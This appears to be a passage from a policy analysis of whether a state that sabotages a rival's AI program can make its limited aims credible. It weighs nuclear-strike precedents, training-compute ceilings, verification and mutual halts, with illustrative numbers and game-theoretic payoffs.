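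A date would help too. If A had said that it wanted B to stop large training runs for 12 months, a second strike in the tenth month would be consistent with that, and a strike in the fourteenth would expose it as false. "Only delay" has no such test. (A stated ceiling on training compute might serve the same purpose by telling B how much it could safely rebuild.)

Each further strike also adds to the total risk of war. If each round carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance over ten rounds would be about 18%. Later rounds might well be riskier than the first, because B would have had time to prepare a response and its public would be angrier.

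*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated rounds made the competition worse, even though each state could punish the other in the next round. Adding preemptive strikes or the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring also made it worse. Cooperation became possible once the model included dangers that both sides share, such as misaligned AI. A game this simple can't predict what governments will do, but it is a reason not to assume that repeated strikes would teach both sides where the limits are.

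The strikes would probably have to spread as well. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms, hardware and methods for training across many locations will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. A could start by striking a few campuses used only to train models, but five years later it might have to hit ordinary data centers across the country to get the same delay. B would see A's targets expand without any change in A's stated aim.

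### What happened after Osirak

States have attacked nuclear programs several times, and those attacks are the closest available evidence of what follows a preventive strike. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid, says that Israel first used diplomatic pressure to try to slow the Iraqi program while its air force planned the attack.

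Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, but it also set off a covert weapons program that hadn't existed before. That program was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. For years many people considered the raid a clear success, but skeptics argue that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a bomb, and that Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried.

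So the raid seems to have slowed Iraq's technical progress while making its leaders more determined. The raid's defenders can fairly say that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But ending the program took a war and years of intrusive inspections, and Israel couldn't have counted on either in 1981.

After the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. With this policy, which became known as the Begin doctrine, Israel openly claimed the kind of veto that A might end up exercising. Israel acted on it again in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in Syria. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli think tank INSS, views both strikes favorably but warns that other countries treat such attacks as aggression and that the enemy's response could grow into all-out war.

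Syria is the best case for the view that one strike can be enough, because it neither retaliated nor rebuilt its reactor after Israel destroyed it. Israel didn't admit to the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's government to do nothing. But Syria was a weak state that relied on foreign help for its reactor, and it fell into civil war four years after the attack. B would have its own engineers and much more money.

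The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that careful strikes may temporarily halt a program, but states with advanced nuclear skills may respond by intensifying their efforts. An attack can also drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. B would have one of the world's leading AI industries, so it would be far closer to the advanced states than to Syria.

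### The declared limits of the 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. American officials quickly described the operation as limited. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the mission was not about regime change, and Vice President JD Vance said the United States was at war with Iran's nuclear program, not with Iran. President Trump was less consistent, threatening much larger attacks if Iran didn't make peace and asking online why there wouldn't be a regime change if Iran's rulers couldn't make the country great again.

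At first the limits seemed to hold. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, nobody died there, and a ceasefire followed within days. A proponent of limited strikes could argue that Iran understood the strikes were limited, but it could equally have suspected the worst and been too weak to fight a bigger war.

Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, during negotiations over the nuclear program. This time they launched hundreds of strikes, killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and called on Iranians to take over their government. Lrytas' *TATENA vadovas* (2026) reports that Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the main reasons for the war, while also maintaining that the June strikes had completely destroyed the program.

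Washington may have wanted only to damage the nuclear program in June and decided on something larger in February, so the second attack doesn't prove that the first declaration was a lie. Much had happened in between, including the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters in January, and Israel's prime minister had lobbied Trump for a joint attack on Iran's leadership. Whether Washington had lied or changed its mind made very little difference to Iran. The same president ordered both attacks, so the change can't be attributed to a new government with different views.

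Iran also hadn't done what its attackers wanted, since it kept its enriched uranium and refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. But it doesn't seem to have provoked the war by rebuilding the main sites. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the nuclear facilities damaged in either year, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* relays a CNN report of repair work at two other places, Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, the three sites the United States had bombed in 2025. A state in B's position might conclude that leaving its damaged sites unrepaired would not protect it.

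The attacks haven't settled the nuclear question either. In August, experts thought Iran might still have enough 60% enriched uranium to make up to ten bombs after further processing, as Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports. By then Trump had declared a ceasefire over, after an exchange of fire in July that Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mediators Try to Salvage Diplomacy After US-Iran Strikes* (2026) describes. By September he had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA could not verify an underground enrichment plant and Trump said no nuclear deal was needed. Seventeen months after the first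 American strikes, the attackers knew less about the program than they would have with inspectors inside, and that uncertainty gave them a reason to strike again.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, B has nuclear weapons. This should make A much more reluctant to strike at all, and even more reluctant to strike five times. If A were willing to keep striking anyway, it would show B an alarming tolerance for risk.

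Nuclear and AI programs also recover differently. A bomb takes about as much enriched uranium today as it did decades ago, so a nuclear program that loses three years faces the same job when it resumes. An AI program's job gets easier because algorithms and chips improve in the meantime, partly through work in other countries. Iran has apparently not repaired its main sites, whereas B rebuilds at full speed in the simulation. Fear of another attack may explain some of Iran's inaction, and poverty and war may explain the rest. If fear is the main reason, B might hold back too, and the simulated delays would be too short.

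After a strike, no attacker could be sure of finding every remaining copy of B's methods and saved models, whereas Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium is a physical stock that somebody could, in principle, find and remove. But B can't use those methods and models for a frontier program without many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a few hundred kilograms of uranium.

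B is also in a worse position than Iran because A is still developing the technology it is denying to B. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly did, so delaying Iran's program didn't help them get any. If leads in AI compound, every further strike adds to A's advantage, so B has more reason than Iran had to suspect that a strike against a danger is also a grab for power.

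### Would a few years be enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. On this view, a delay of one to three years could be a success. They also argue that threats help even against a rival determined to go ahead, because the rival has to divert money from research to protection and may choose less dangerous methods. Wary governments, they say, wouldn't agree to a halt without some way to detect and stop violations.

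A few years can be long enough to negotiate an agreement. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took about 20 months from the interim deal to the final text, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took about two and a half years. But neither negotiation followed recent attacks between the parties, and the Iran negotiators could rely on experienced inspectors, while inspectors for AI would have to start almost from nothing.

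The simulation's author doubts that time gained by bombing would be worth much. The attack would convince B that A threatened its security, so B would move its best projects into hardened sites under military control. If A imposed monitoring by force, B would have a strong incentive to evade it. Iran's treatment of inspectors since June 2025 supports this, although Iran had been hiding things from them long before then.

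Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their reply in September 2025, between the two attacks on Iran, and compared MAIM to what they called the ongoing American preemption of Iran's nuclear efforts. At the time, Iran could seem like an example of limited force that had worked. After the second attack, it now looks more like an example of how hard it is to stop after one round of strikes.

Their argument works better for a threat that is never carried out. If the danger of sabotage gets A and B to negotiate before any data centers are destroyed, there is nothing to rebuild and no deadline. But the simulation also weakens the threat, because B may decide it can tolerate losing a year or two. Once A has struck, it has perhaps three years, and possibly much less, to persuade a country it has just bombed to accept inspectors. It would have a better chance if it had offered B a draft agreement before the first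 attack, because B would see the same draft offered afterwards as terms of surrender.

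## Could a ceiling on training compute serve as a declared end state?

If A has struck once and might strike again, B needs to know what would make the attacks stop. A declared end state is the condition A gives for stopping. The obvious candidate is a ceiling on training compute, under which B may train any model as long as no training run uses more than a stated number of operations. A's stated aim of only delaying B's program doesn't qualify, because B can't do anything to satisfy it.

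A credible end state has to pass five tests:

1. B can meet it.
2. Both governments can see whether B has met it.
3. It serves the aim that A announced.
4. It doesn't shift as time passes.
5. Meeting it ends the attacks.

Kennedy's demand in 1962 did fairly well on all five. Moscow could ship its missiles home, American aircraft could photograph them leaving, and their removal ended the danger Kennedy had named. But the two governments argued for weeks over whether "offensive weapons" included some light bombers, and Kennedy kept the quarantine in place until Khrushchev agreed to withdraw those too. A ceiling on training compute may leave less room for this kind of dispute because it starts with a number.

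### What the number counts

The earlier rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. Consider a dense model, in which every weight works on every token, with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. It needs

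6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which would fit just under a ceiling of 10²⁶.

B's developers choose the size of the model and the amount of data beforehand, so they can calculate how much compute a training run will use before they start it. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty contains the best-developed ceiling, say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. B's government can comply with a compute ceiling just by stopping its companies from starting runs that would exceed it.

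Several laws already use training-compute thresholds, but they impose duties on developers and don't ban training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a class with extra obligations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). EU guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). California requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and those with revenue over $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York has amended its law to follow California's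 definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ would restrict B far more than one of 10²⁶. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a ceiling there would hold B near the present frontier. A ceiling of 10²⁴ is below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, about 3 × 10²⁴. B could keep its existing models, but it would have to train new ones with less compute than companies used for some models two years ago.

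### Why the ceiling has to fall

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

in three years. A ceiling fixed at 10²⁶ would by then allow B to train something far beyond today's best models. To hold B at the same capability, A would have to cut the ceiling by a factor of 27. A could say truthfully that its aim hadn't changed, but B would see its terms tightened every year. Chinese analysts already have an example in Nvidia's H20 chip, which met one set of American limits until Washington stopped its sale.

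Scher and colleagues make the common assumption that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, but recent estimates vary widely. In October 2026 Tadepalli pooled several that are close to threefold. In one, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Another, based on falling prices for running open models, gives 3.2-fold.

Those figures leave out much of what developers now do to improve a model after the first phase of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho tries to count everything, and his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, or ninefold among the developers with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a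 higher estimate, though it relies partly on the author's weighting of the data. A ceiling would have to cover all of a model's training, so Ho's broad estimate is the most relevant.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a 10²⁶ run would need after three years |
|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold (the usual assumption) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 4.6 × 10²³ |
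| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 10²³ |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10²⁰ |

In the tenfold case, someone with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could match today's 10²⁶ run in about ten weeks. Ho calls the evidence for all such numbers "pretty shoddy", so A would have to choose a ceiling without knowing which row of the table applied.

A ceiling might hold up better than this if many improvements pay off mainly in large runs, because a state confined to small ones would gain less from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. By Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. But the experiments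 stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times below the MIRI ceiling. Better training data also seems to account for much of the progress, and nothing suggests that it helps only in large runs.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A could publish a schedule that lowers the ceiling to a third of its level every January, so that B knew the terms in advance. But after one big discovery the scheduled ceilings would be much too high, and A would want to change them.

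A schedule of cuts could also be unfair to B. Suppose A bases the cuts on the best methods in its own laboratories and keeps those methods secret. If B's methods improve more slowly, the models B is permitted to train will get worse each year, even though A can say it is only holding capability steady.

The MIRI draft addresses erosion of the ceiling by restricting the research that causes it, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and be stationed in organizations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But if A demanded this after a strike, B would have to let foreign officials question its scientists, and the demand would look much less limited than a ceiling on compute alone.

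Somebody also has to decide when to lower the ceiling. In the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower it immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. A and B have no such body, so after a strike A would set the ceiling alone.

A also can't adopt a threshold from civilian law and rely on legislators to update it. California will review its definition every year so that it still covers frontier models, and the European Commission has to keep its thresholds in line with the state of the art. Those numbers may well rise, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, whereas a ceiling meant to hold capability constant would have to fall.

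### What counts as one run

Even with an agreed number, B could do a good deal of training that the number doesn't obviously cover.

Reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from attempting tasks, is now a large part of training. Producing the attempts takes about two operations per weight per token instead of six, and B could argue that this is ordinary use of a model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on this later phase, using a smaller model. California's law partly addresses the problem by counting reinforcement learning and later modifications toward the original run's total. The MIRI draft also counts reinforcement learning, and it limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. It needs that second limit because between 50 and 100 models had already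 passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

B could also use an existing model to write training data for a new one. A dense model with a trillion weights would use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to write 15 trillion tokens, a third as much as the training run that uses them. A ceiling on "training" might not cover any of this compute.

Distillation makes the gap wider. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. New York's law originally covered models of any size distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley reports that the amended version dropped this. If A's companies kept selling access to their best models, B could distill them and improve quickly while staying under the ceiling.

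A training ceiling also doesn't limit how much compute a finished model uses. Newer models can work on a problem before they answer, and they do better with more time. B could use ten times as much compute on each important question without changing its models' weights.

Finally, B could spread one run over many places. The MIRI draft exempts a group of chips from monitoring only if it has no more capacity than 16 H100s. A group at that limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such groups working together with no loss of speed would need a week. In practice, slow connections between the groups would make the run take considerably longer, and the draft bans research into reducing that delay.

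Good drafting would solve some of these problems. The ceiling could apply to all the compute behind a model, including the compute used to generate its training data and to train its teacher model. It could also cover chips that work together from different locations. But each addition requires A to know more about what B's computers are doing, and A may not be able to find out.

### Who could check

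Inspectors can check a ceiling by finding the chips and then determining what they are used for. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power demand. They think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000, but are unsure about one with 1,000. Their figures for training speed show how much a hidden site of each size could undermine an agreement.

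| Hidden H100s | Could A find them? | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 | With difficulty | 32 years | 4 months |

A could check a ceiling of 10²⁶ largely from outside, with satellites and records of chip sales, because B would need a site that A could probably find in order to exceed it. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would require inspectors all over B. Since erosion forces the ceiling down, an agreement that A can verify from outside in its first year may need inspectors by its third. Barnett and Scher warn that threats of sabotage could face the same problem if frontier training stops needing many thousands of chips.

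The draft proposes several ways to monitor the sites B declares. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the machines, and meters would record their power use, heat and network traffic. B's operators would declare each job, and inspectors would rerun some to see whether the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than serving customers does, so slower cables could also keep a building from being used for large training runs. Such monitoring has a precedent at nuclear sites, where the International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

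Verification would be far less intrusive if the chips could report their own use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", in which either controls on the chip supply or mechanisms in the hardware would stop any training run that passes the threshold. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such hardware mechanisms in the previous year. They estimated that chips secure against a competent state would take another two to five years to develop, which means late 2027 at the earliest. Until then, they say, verification needs either people on site or chips that are switched off.

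A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union gives some idea of how a ceiling on training compute could work out. The two countries agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for a quantitative limit. But each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, and Washington accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. The treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure yields. They had this trouble even though neither was bombing the other's test sites on the basis of its estimates.

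False alarms would be a serious problem if A were willing to attack whenever its methods flagged a violation. Suppose B runs 200 large but legal training jobs a year, and A's methods wrongly flag 1% of them. A will get about two false alarms a year even if B complies fully. A flag can justify a request for an inspection, but if A also treats it as grounds for an attack, B can't make itself safe by staying under the ceiling.

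### What rivals would miss and misread

Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that states watching a rival's AI program will sometimes overestimate it and sometimes underestimate it. Chips, data centers and compute are the easiest things to count. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new model architecture that mattered more than any stockpile. DeepSeek's R1 model, which reached a high standard in January 2025 with much less compute than American companies had used, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

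Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and that at least a dozen American laboratories would need watching. The watched state would also have good reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower. Spying creates its own problem too, because a spy who can measure B's progress can usually also steal it.

A ceiling would make A less likely to misread B's stockpile of chips. A would have to judge only whether B had run a computation above a certain size, rather than how close B was to superintelligence. Buying chips for a cloud service wouldn't violate the ceiling.

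A ceiling would not solve the problem of the missed architecture, and might make that mistake more likely, since A's analysts would be looking for large runs. Suppose B obeys the ceiling and discovers a method that makes a 10²⁵ run as good as a 10²⁷ one. If A finds out, it must either accept a result it went to the brink of war to prevent or attack a state that complied with the agreement. In the earlier illustration, a strike on a state that had stayed well behind an agreed line raised the probability B assigned to a bid for dominance to 84%. B's leaders can foresee this before they agree to a ceiling, so they have reason to doubt that complying would end the attacks.

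### Three other end states

A's main alternatives to capping the size of a training run are to ban intelligence recursion, cap the total number of AI chips B owns, or limit what B's models can do.

| | Training ceiling | Recursion ban | Chip cap | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can B meet it?** | Easily | Yes, if both agree where recursion begins | Yes, at great cost to its economy | Not with confidence, since B learns the result after training |
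| **Can both sides see it?** | Yes for large runs | Only from inside the laboratories | Yes for large sites | Only by testing B's models |
| **Does it serve A's aim?** | Roughly | Closely | Roughly, with much other damage | Closely |
| **Does it stay put?** | No | Mostly | No | Mostly, if the tests stay hard |
| **Would it end the attacks?** | Not if B finds a better method | Not while the two disagree about the line | Not if B gets far more from each chip | Only if A trusts the tests |

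The recursion ban would prohibit what MAIM's proponents fear most, and it wouldn't need changing each time an algorithm improved. Its weakness is that recursion starts gradually, in a way Delaney calls "quite fuzzy and continuous". One measure of this change at OpenAI is how often contributors to Codex, its coding tool, merge code that would have taken very high effort. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which they did so rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026, with no obvious point at which to draw a line.

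It is also the hardest of these conditions to verify. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research, because the research looks like any other use. B could require a named person to approve every experiment, and inspectors could check the signatures, but a tired manager might sign whatever the AI proposed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an idea they call speculative, in which an AI inspector would read a laboratory's code and commands on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying. Each government would also have to trust an inspector that it hadn't built alone.

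A cap on chips avoids the argument about what counts as a training run. It would limit reinforcement learning, synthetic data and long answers, since all of them need chips. The MIRI draft includes a similar measure, a power to limit yearly production of AI chips so that no member can stockpile enough to build superintelligence quickly. But a cap would also leave fewer chips for B's banks, hospitals and army, so it is the condition most likely to make B lose its standing as a power.

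A cap also becomes less restrictive over time. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If A counts operations per second, B can get considerably more work out of the same total by replacing old chips with new ones. B would also have to gather its chips at declared sites so that A could count them. Chips in a few known places are easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues regard as an advantage, but a country that had just lost several data centers would not see it that way.

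The capability limit comes closest to what A cares about. If A fears AI that can break into its nuclear command systems, it would naturally demand that B not build it. But B can't be sure what a model will do until it has trained it, so it might break the limit by accident. B could also train a model to fail the tests, and A would have trouble proving that B had done so. A more basic problem, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, is that armies want the hazardous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt.

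European law combines the two approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more compute than the threshold is highly capable, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same class if it judges that model equally capable. This works for regulation, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork. If A used the same rule to decide when to launch missiles, it would have the discretion that an end state is supposed to remove.

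### A ceiling with an end date

Most of the trouble with a training ceiling comes from how long it has to last. If A wants a year's delay, it can set the ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP, leave it unchanged for 12 months, and then let it lapse. Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold over the year, a run at the ceiling in the last month would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. B could exceed the ceiling in about four months with 1,000 hidden chips, so A would want some inspections, but it wouldn't have to question B's scientists or collect every small cluster.

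A ceiling can't do the same for denial. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten years, which 16 H100s could do in a little over a day. To keep B below that capability indefinitely, A would have to control research and small computers as well as large runs. B's analysts can work this out, so if A announces a ceiling with no end date, they should conclude that A either hasn't thought about how long the ceiling will work or expects to demand more later.

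B can't tell what A wants from an end date alone, because a state seeking dominance might offer the same 12 months if it thought that was all it needed. B would have to look at what A was training in the meantime.

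## Would the striking state accept the same limit?

If A halts its own large training runs and B can confirm it, B learns more about A's aims than from any statement, because a state that wants a lasting lead in AI has to keep training better models, while one that wants only to gain time can stop. Such a halt is the best candidate for the convincing step that, in the earlier illustration, cut B's belief that A was bidding for dominance from 56% to 11%.

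The halt has to set A back, though. If A had finished its largest training run the week before and needed six months to build products from it, it would lose little by promising not to start another. A could also stop training and use its best existing models for AI research. Delaney observes that a government expecting sabotage might decide not to race visibly, and B would worry about what A was doing in secret.

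### One ceiling for two unequal states

Even an honest halt can leave the two states in very different positions. Suppose that after the strike A has a million advanced chips and B has 200,000. Both accept a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP on new training runs and keep their existing models. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the first example.

If each state uses a tenth of its chips for training, A can complete about 126 training runs at the ceiling each year and B about 25. A probably also has more researchers, and they can try five times as many ideas and keep the best. If one copy of a model needs ten chips, A can run 90,000 copies on its remaining chips and B can run 18,000. If A was ahead when the ceiling took effect, its copies will also be better.

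B still benefits from the ceiling, because A could otherwise put five times as much compute as B into its largest run. Under the ceiling, the two states' new models start from the same amount of compute, and B can narrow the remaining gap by copying A's methods.

The most dangerous difference is how fast each state could break out of the agreement. Using all its chips, A could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, while B would need 145. If either state would take two months to detect a violation and organize a response, the ceiling would protect only A, because A could finish training before B responded.

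### Freezing, cutting or waiting

A and B could also limit the number of chips. They might freeze their stocks where they are, or each give up the same share. Or A might add no chips until B caught up.

| Arrangement | Chips afterwards | Time to train a 10²⁷ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A 1,000,000; B 200,000 | A 29 days; B 145 days |
| Each gives up 60% | A 400,000; B 80,000 | A 72 days; B about a year |
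| A waits for parity | 1,000,000 each | 29 days each |

A freeze is the easiest limit to negotiate because nobody has to dismantle anything. But if B had 400,000 chips before the attack and lost half of them, a freeze would make that loss permanent, which a state seeking dominance might welcome.

The proportional cut gives both states more warning of a breakout but leaves the ratio at five to one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan at an unequal ratio, 5:5:3. It held for more than a decade, but many Japanese naval officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

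Waiting for parity is the hardest of these to reconcile with a bid for dominance. If B doubled its chips every year, A would have to stop adding chips for about 28 months while B caught up. But if A attacked because it feared losing control of AI, waiting would let B build what A feared, and at parity either state could train a dangerous model within a month.

A could avoid that problem by coming down to B's level, which would mean switching off 800,000 chips. It could instead switch off only half its chips, the same share that B lost. That would restore the ratio from before the strike and give B good evidence that A hadn't meant to gain from the attack. But it would be very difficult politically, because a government that had just risked a war to slow its rival would have to explain to its own public why it was also idling half the country's AI industry.

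### Who stops first

A could halt its own program months before any attack, invite B to do the same, and strike only if B pressed on. B would then have time to verify the halt and a chance to avoid the attack. Under the numbers used earlier for a limit that A already obeyed, B would put the probability of a bid for dominance at only about 5% after a strike. But A gives up progress whether or not B follows, and if A was already behind, it falls further behind.

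President Kennedy tried this order with nuclear tests. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and by August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy had some advantages that A would lack. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside, and both had recently finished a large series of tests.

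If A instead halts the morning after the strike, B has to decide how to respond before it can confirm the halt. A would also lose very little at first by halting, even if it sought dominance. If the strike sets B back 12 months, A can pause for three and still end up nine months further ahead than it was before the strike. Only a 12-month pause would cancel the gain, so the length of the halt matters more to B than the announcement.

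In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had stepped up its testing shortly beforehand. The moratorium lasted about a year and a half, and the United States never joined. If A halted its own AI development just after crippling B's data centers, the timing would look at least as convenient.

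A could also promise to stop only after B had complied. That would be safest for A, but a state seeking dominance would make the same promise, and B would have to give up most of its bargaining power before finding out whether A meant it. The two could instead trade smaller steps, with A idling one campus when B admits inspectors to one site, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated. But this takes time, and A presumably attacked because it thought time was short.

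### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a leader that offers restraint once others accept inspection. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that his country was willing to give them up. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines onward, and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the system was working.

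Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its taking effect. They would work out the controls separately and keep the Security Council veto.

Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories and abandoned its own bomb project while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Gromyko's sequence would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building a bomb. In December 1946 the commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Moscow's consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

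The United States made its offer less persuasive by exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. A might likewise keep training new models while it negotiated. American scientists would also have kept their knowledge after the bombs were gone, just as A's researchers would keep theirs.

But a better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and there is little sign that he would have traded it for any system with intrusive inspections. B would have more reason for distrust than Stalin did, because the United States hadn't bombed Soviet laboratories before making its offer.

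### When restraint pays

Game theory can help explain when two rivals would keep to a limit. In the basic version of Root's model, A and B sabotage each other in equilibrium, and A would be worse off if it stopped on its own.

In another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the payoffs of racing without including sabotage. Two equal countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One will reach AGI first and get the larger benefit, while the other gets a smaller benefit from adopting it later. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, the payoffs for both are reduced to account for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

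Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country accelerating alone has a 75% chance of being first.

| | If the shared cost is 10 | If the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When the cost is 30, each does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint can last once it exists. In general, a country is tempted to break restraint if

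(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c,

where x is the chance that a country holding back alone still gets there first, W and L are the values of being first and second, and c is the shared cost. Here the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20.

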